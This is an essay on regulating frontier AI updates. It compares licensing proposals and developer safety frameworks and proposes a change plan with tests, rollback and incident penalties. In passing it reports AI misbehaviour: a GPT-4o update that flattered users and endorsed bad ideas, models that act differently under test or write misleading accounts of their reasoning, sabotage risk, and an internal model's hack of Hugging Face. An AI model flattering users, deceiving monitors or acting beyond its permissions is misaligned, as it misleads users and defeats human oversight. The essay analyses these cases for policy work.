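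The duties are lighter for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The older model must have completed the full process and been found to have acceptable risks, and the developer must know it well. The new model must score no higher on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk. The developer must also have no good reason to think that a difference between the two models makes the new one more dangerous. If these conditions are met, the developer can skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise calls for. It also doesn't have to update its report every six months, as it otherwise would for its most capable models.

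The lighter duties save time and money on real updates, but they reward developers for keeping a model's capabilities down more than for making it safer. A developer that releases a slightly weaker, cheaper version of last year's model can qualify without doing any new safety work, while a rival that releases a more capable model with far better safeguards doesn't qualify because its benchmark scores went up. The lighter duties are therefore most useful for small, cheap versions and least useful for the flagship models over which developers compete hardest.

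The developer also runs the benchmarks, and it wants high scores for advertising the model but low ones for applying the code. A large discrepancy between the two should at least be easy to notice. Comparing each version with a fully assessed model limits cumulative drift, as long as a version that had the lighter treatment can't serve as the reference for the next one.

### The proposals side by side

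The White House accord is missing from this comparison because it grants no permission. The FRONTIER row describes the July text.

| Proposal or practice | What is approved | Which update triggers a new review | What a safer developer gains | Who can withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House practice since June 2026 | Some releases, case by case | No published rule | Nothing published | The administration |
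| California's SB 53 | Nothing; the developer publishes a report | A substantial modification, as the developer defines it, requires a new report | No legal privilege | Nobody; the state can seek fines |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing before release; verifiers assess the largest developers | A substantial modification requires a new report; the regulator would define the term | No privilege in the official summary | The Secretary of Commerce, by temporary order |
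| MONITOR Act | Each advanced model, before release | Hashim and colleagues mention no test | Hashim and colleagues mention no privilege | The government could block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Models, before internal use or release | Hashim and colleagues mention no test, but growth limits could cover all updates together | Less exposure to liability | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | Nothing; evaluators assess periodically | Hashim mentions no test | Hashim mentions no privilege | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
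| OpenAI's blueprint | Nothing; CAISI evaluates and recommends | A version that crosses a threshold not yet set | No faster release | Nobody |
| EU code of practice | Nothing before release; the developer reports to the AI Office | A change that materially undermines the case for accepting the risks | Lighter duties, if the model is also no more capable | The Commission, which can restrict or recall a model under the AI Act |

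Only the EU code eases any requirements for a model because it is safe. Under the others, a safer developer can expect fewer fines, orders or lawsuits, which gives it a reason to avoid disasters but doesn't let it release updates sooner than its rivals. As written, the American proposals would be poor tests of whether faster updates make firms compete over safety.

### The case for licensing

The strongest reason to review a frontier model before release is that some releases can't be undone. The maker of the X-ray program can return every hospital to the previous version, but a developer can't take back a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, after publishing them or after a thief copies them. Lawsuits are also a weak deterrent for the largest disasters.

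ARI reports that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their voluntary safety promises in the past two years. Representative Jacobs says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that "No industry gets to police itself". Competition makes voluntary promises hard to keep, whereas a licence binds every developer at once.

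Licensing also lets a regulator reward careful developers with faster reviews, which it can't do if no review is required. This argument could easily be misused to justify slowing everyone down just to create a delay to waive, so it works best where the review is worth having anyway.

A licence for release still leaves part of the risk uncovered. OpenAI warns that evaluations triggered by deployment may not give the government enough information about how capabilities change over time, including in models that companies use only internally. A developer could build a series of powerful models, using each to help build the next, without ever applying for a licence. Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act draft addresses this most directly, by having evaluators test models before internal use.

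### The objections

Many critics fear that the companies would capture the regulator. Most of the expertise is inside a few developers, and two of them have already written proposals under which the government couldn't block a model by itself. Developers would also know best which definition of a substantial modification would exempt their own releases. ARI would let developers advise while the government writes the standards. The July FRONTIER Act would have required the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry. Capture is a real danger, but it isn't a good argument for the present arrangement, in which the companies write most of the rules themselves.

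Licensing could also keep out new firms. If each approval costs $10 million, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue, but half for a start-up with $20 million. To avoid this, most of the proposals cover only very powerful models or very large developers, but that can leave gaps. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer would need a private verifier only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. One that spent $12 billion and took in $4 billion would be exempt, however dangerous its models were. A well-funded laboratory with no products, and so no revenue, would avoid even the annual audit. The regulator could raise these thresholds, but the official summary mentions no power to lower them.

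A harder objection is that nobody has good enough tests. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He favours a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Applying the FRONTIER Act's standard takes considerable judgement, because it depends on whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If each update added some benefit and a little risk, every version might pass while the total risk kept rising.

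Supporters can reply that a regulator can start without a complete test of safety. It can check whether a developer's weights are secure, whether the developer's monitoring detects a planted fault, and how quickly the developer can withdraw a version. It can also refuse permission when the evidence is poor. The lack of tests is a bigger problem for approving updates in advance than for licensing in general, because the regulator has to know today which test a future version must pass. If it doesn't know, it can review important updates one at a time or accept that it is mostly trusting the developer.

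Government discretion worries people on different sides of the debate. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government's creative use of export controls in the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can affect free speech more than direct pressure on particular kinds of speech. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote such a restrictive draft because a capricious administration had targeted it. Platformer described inconsistent policy even within the government, with one group of officials working to phase out Anthropic's models while another worked to give federal agencies more access to them.

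Officials are already stopping releases without published criteria. A licensing law could make this worse by giving them a permanent power to delay companies they dislike, but it could also improve the situation by setting rules for these decisions. The July FRONTIER Act would have required a written finding for any order restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, put the burden of proof on the Secretary at a hearing, and let the developer go to court. Federal officials could not have restricted a model on that ground in any other way, although they might still have cited other grounds, such as export controls.

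Those protections could delay action against a dangerous update. An update can be dangerous without posing an imminent catastrophe, and a verifier might need months to show how serious the risk is. If the Secretary could act only on an imminent risk, the developer could keep selling and updating the model in the meantime.

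## Designing update rules that reward safety among AI developers

Without a federal law, AI developers mostly decide for themselves which updates are safe enough to release, and the leading developers have each published a safety framework. A regulator that wanted to approve changes in advance would probably start from these frameworks, because developers already have staff and tests organized around them. But developers can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like, and often do.

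### How developers compete on safety now

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls competition over safety a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it is known for. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates do, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

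This is a form of safety competition, but the reward is staff and reputation, and firms earn it only for practices that outsiders can see. The evidence is Amodei's own recollection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates name a practice mainly to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of how much the practice matters. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic draws other companies into a race for capability as well as safety. Amodei partly concedes this, since he thinks the leading company has the most influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field.

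Safety work can also shorten a developer's lead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called the delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. A rule that exempted careful developers from a six-week review would give them that time back.

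### Three frameworks and their revisions

ARI claims that the three leading developers, presumably Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have all retreated from their safety promises. The claim fits Anthropic best. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the promise had an exception for extreme emergencies. Anthropic later broadened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

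In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It also dropped its commitment to security that could keep state-level attackers from stealing its models, and now only recommends such security for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

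Anthropic kept its existing protections and added some new duties. Every three to six months, it now publishes a report on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. It also publishes safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met one of these goals, building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

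In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The timing was awkward because Anthropic applied that standard for the first time eight days later, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's reason for the change was that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from theft.

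The other revision concerned AI that can do AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a much higher one. The company no longer had to make the full argument for safety that the old threshold would have required, although it had just published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work.

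Anthropic argued that the old policy gave it a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting this could trigger a pause or very costly safeguards. The same problem would arise under any update rule that let a developer judge whether its own model had reached a threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets out how the company will respond to rivals once a model can automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every rival with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay if it has to. But if even one close rival can't, neither promise applies, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing anyway. This may well be the most likely situation, because the leading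 developers are close together and one careless company would cancel the second promise.

OpenAI's record is more mixed. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is still the foundation of its approach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, said the 2025 revision gave more attention to the risk that a model used inside the company pursues goals of its own, but found the safeguards against this inadequate. OpenAI also promised to publish reports on how well its safeguards work, as The Decoder noted. But it stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk because it thought persuasion didn't meet its criteria. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months after OpenAI's revision.

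Under the revision, OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

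The text of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) shows less evidence of a retreat. The April 2026 version adds lower thresholds that trigger precautions sooner and raises the recommended level of security against theft. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges it an improvement overall but finds the new section on governance thin. Google's conduct is better evidence against it, since the company did not publish safety information on Gemini 2.5 Pro until about three weeks after it first offered the model to the public in March 2025.

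When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptable, it may also consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk.

ARI is right about Anthropic, partly right about OpenAI, and less convincing about Google. The clauses about rivals worry me more than any single revision. If each developer can point to the weakest safeguards among the others, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them. A legal minimum would prevent this, because no developer could fall below it, whatever its rivals did.

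### Faster releases and shorter tests

OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. In April 2025, people familiar with its testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had only days to evaluate some new models. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. It released GPT-5 that August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December.

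Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a full round of evaluations every three months, and the company finished one round three days late. It found that the schedule forced teams to put frequency ahead of quality, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months.

A developer that releases a model every two months and tests thoroughly every six will release two of every three models after only a lighter check. That is fine if the lighter check can detect when a full one is needed. But developers don't publish how many hours they spend testing each release in a form that outsiders can compare, so outsiders can't easily tell whether automation has made up for the shorter testing time. A regulator should ask for these figures before it grants any advance approval.

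### The GPT-4o update

After an OpenAI update in April 2025, GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, began flattering users. The new version praised bad ideas, validated users' doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and, on 2 May, published *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* to explain what had gone wrong.

The update had looked good in OpenAI's automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and in a trial with a small number of users. The company also ran its usual safety tests for dangerous abilities and harmful answers. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

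Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a particularly poor safeguard in this case. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this had weakened another signal that limited flattery. People often like being flattered, so the fault that the training had introduced was likely to improve the new version's results in a trial that measured whether users liked it.

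The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. Users had the faulty version for up to five days. If OpenAI had needed a 60-day review before restoring the previous version, users would have had the faulty one for more than two months.

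The company's framework would probably not have stopped this update, because it covers capabilities that could cause severe harm and the update added none. Google DeepMind's rule for later versions has a similar gap. It requires a full assessment if a version has meaningful new capabilities, or performs materially better, in a way that could undermine the case for accepting the risks. A version that is no more capable but treats people worse wouldn't meet that condition.

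A change plan would have needed a test for flattery to catch the fault. Suppose the test included 1,000 conversations in which a user describes a bad idea, such as stopping necessary medication, and the earlier version endorsed the idea in 10% of them. With a non-inferiority margin of 3 percentage points, a new version that also endorsed 10% would pass, because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 2.6 points. A version that endorsed 18% would clearly fail. Running a test conversation costs much less than adding a patient to a study, so AI developers can run enough conversations to use stricter margins than Fibresolve's 10 points.

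But a plan written a year earlier might have left out flattery, just as the X-ray firm's plan could have left out patients with chest tubes. A plan should therefore let expert testers hold back an update when something seems wrong, even if they can't yet measure it. It should also treat a new training signal as a major change, especially if the signal is based on what users like.

OpenAI made some of these changes itself. It promised to treat problems such as flattery or deception as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some users try updates early and give feedback. These commitments were not binding, and a company under more pressure to release could reverse them.

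### A model change plan

The plan below combines these lessons with those from medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants. I chose its numbers to show how the parts fit together, and a regulator would have to set its own.

| Change | Before release, the developer | It needs a full review if |
|---|---|---|
| Safety fix | Checks that the fix works and notifies the regulator the same day | It weakens another safeguard |
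| Small retraining | Runs every agreed test against the comparison version | A dangerous ability comes near its threshold, or the training uses a new kind of reward |
| New tool | Tests the model with the tool and the agreed permissions | The model can do more without human approval |
| Changed safeguard | Tests whether attackers succeed more often | They do, by more than the agreed margin |

Under this plan, the developer from the previous section could release its loophole fix at once. The biology training would need a full review, because it makes the model much better at something dangerous. For the browser tool, the developer would only have to run the tests if the plan already allowed a browser that asks the user before it sends a message or buys anything. If the model could do these things without asking, the tool would need a review.

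Whether retraining counts as "small" should depend on its results as well as the computing power it uses. A limit of 1% of the computing power used for the original training would exclude some large changes, but the biology training could fall well below it, so the tests have to detect large changes in the model that stay under the limit.

Rules should also require a full review when a developer can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, not only when it has proof. OpenAI took this approach in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. It had reached that conclusion the night before. Under such a rule, a developer couldn't avoid review by running vague tests, because an uncertain result would also require one. The rule would delay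 some harmless updates, but the developer could reduce their number by building better tests.

The developer should compare each update with the last version that went through a full review, so that small changes don't add up unnoticed. Google DeepMind already does this for capabilities. The same comparison should also cover safeguards and behaviour. The developer would have to keep the old version in working order to run new tests on both.

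Suppose a developer may release up to 24 updates a year under the plan, not counting safety fixes. It loses eight of these if someone else discovers a serious incident that it missed or hid, but only one if it finds the incident itself, reports it within three days and fixes it. Hiding an incident then lowers the developer's expected loss only if the chance of discovery is below one in eight. A developer that loses no updates in a year could receive six extra for the next year.

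The plan rewards safety infrastructure because good monitoring lets a developer find incidents before others do, which protects its right to release updates without a full review. Combining many changes into one update to stay under the limit wouldn't let a developer make a larger total change, because every update must pass a comparison with the same version.

The regulator would need to adjust the limit for the number of users, or popular developers would lose updates simply because more people are looking for faults in their models. The adjustment should be only partial, though, because a fault in a popular model also harms more people.

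**Rollback.** The developer should be able to restore the previous version within 24 hours and prove it in a drill twice a year. Restoring an old version can bring back an old loophole, so developers should keep safety fixes separate from the model where possible, for example in a filter that checks its answers. Developers can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so the plan shouldn't cover published weights.

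Someone outside the company has to check the results. California already lets developers design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes this approach. For a change plan, the verifier should rerun a random sample of the tests and run some that the developer hasn't seen.

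### What medical change plans have that this one lacks

The most important difference is intended use. Updates under a medical change plan must stay within it, but people use a general AI model to write code, draft contracts, discuss their health and much else, often in ways its developer never planned. Nobody can test an update on every use, so a model can pass every test in its plan and still get worse at something important.

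A regulator could partly solve this by approving narrower products. A coding assistant that only works inside a company's own software has something close to an intended use, and its developer could agree on tests that cover most of it. The developer could then update the coding assistant faster than its general chatbot, which seems reasonable because less is known about what people do with the chatbot.

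Medical plans also have agreed measures of success. Doctors could eventually establish whether Fibresolve had correctly identified a patient's lung disease. No comparable measure exists for whether a chatbot gave good advice about a divorce, or whether an AI agent would sabotage its developer if it had the chance. Some models may also behave differently during tests or mislead the people monitoring them, which an X-ray program can't do. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), researchers say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it.

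Change plans also face a serious practical difficulty, because they depend on choosing tests in advance and the best tests for AI change quickly. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2024, it stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, arguing that such tests might miss new risks or be stricter than necessary. It also argued that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

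The regulator could let developers add tests to their update plans at any time but require permission to remove a test or relax its pass mark. Old tests would accumulate, and some would become pointless as models learned to pass them easily. Developers would therefore need a quick way to retire a test, for instance by showing that no recent version had come close to failing it. Even with these rules, a plan should probably expire after six months or a year, much sooner than one for a medical device.

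### Models used inside the company

Update rules could miss the most dangerous models if they apply only at public release. Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Mills also reports that unreleased models have already caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

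Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from some kinds of misuse, but the model can still break into other systems or help build a more dangerous successor. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but slowing releases doesn't by itself limit how the company uses a model before release.

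A strict rule for releases could make the problem worse. If a review takes 60 days, the developer can keep making progress by using the model in its own research while its customers wait. The longer the review takes, the larger the gap between what the company has and what the public knows about.

The existing frameworks only partly cover internal use. Google DeepMind requires an internal decision that the risk is acceptable before "high-risk internal deployments" of models that could automate AI research or evade human control. It doesn't require its misuse safeguards for internal deployment, because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it publishes an analysis within 30 days.

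In November 2026, Anthropic also announced a trial rule for models that advance the frontier. The company will wait 14 days after training such a model before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. If Anthropic determined on the day training ended that a model posed greater risks, it could start using the model in research on day 14 and publish its analysis on day 30. It could therefore use the model for 16 days to help build a successor before the public knew anything about it. Fourteen days is also short for thorough testing, since Anthropic found even a three-month cycle too rushed. It may be long enough for automated tests, and it is more than the other proposals guarantee.

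A regulator could require permission for particular uses of a model rather than review every internal version, which would be impractical because developers produce many versions while training a single model. The model change plan would apply when a developer first lets a model run large-scale research with little supervision, change the company's own safety monitoring or act on the open internet. The developer could still study a new model in isolation, which it must do to learn whether the model is safe.

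Faster permission is a weaker incentive for models that developers use only internally. A developer earns nothing directly from a model it doesn't sell, so faster permission is worth only what the model adds to its research. If AI does most of that research, though, this could soon be worth more than an early product launch. A regulator could then offer quicker permission for internal use to developers whose monitoring works. That reward would also speed up the race between developers, so the regulator would need to limit overall progress as well.

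### Rewards set by law and agreements between rivals

Developers could try to end the race themselves by agreeing to slow down together, but they would face legal risk. On 18 September 2026, paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers point mainly to 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him. The subscribers argue that slower progress would reduce the value of what they pay for.

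In their complaint, the subscribers object to the "shortcut" of collective restraint, not to a company slowing down by its own choice. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A developer that took extra precautions to earn faster updates under a public rule would be acting alone, so by the subscribers' own reasoning it should face less legal risk than one that had promised its rivals to hold back.

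A law would also give developers a different reason to cooperate. If four companies agree to delay their next models by six weeks, any of them can gain up to six weeks on the others by secretly breaking the agreement, and a fifth company that never signed gains that time openly. Under an update rule, a developer that spends six weeks improving its monitoring could recover some of that time later through faster updates, whether or not its rivals do the same. It wouldn't have to trust them, but it would have to trust the regulator to keep the reward in place long enough to make the work worthwhile.
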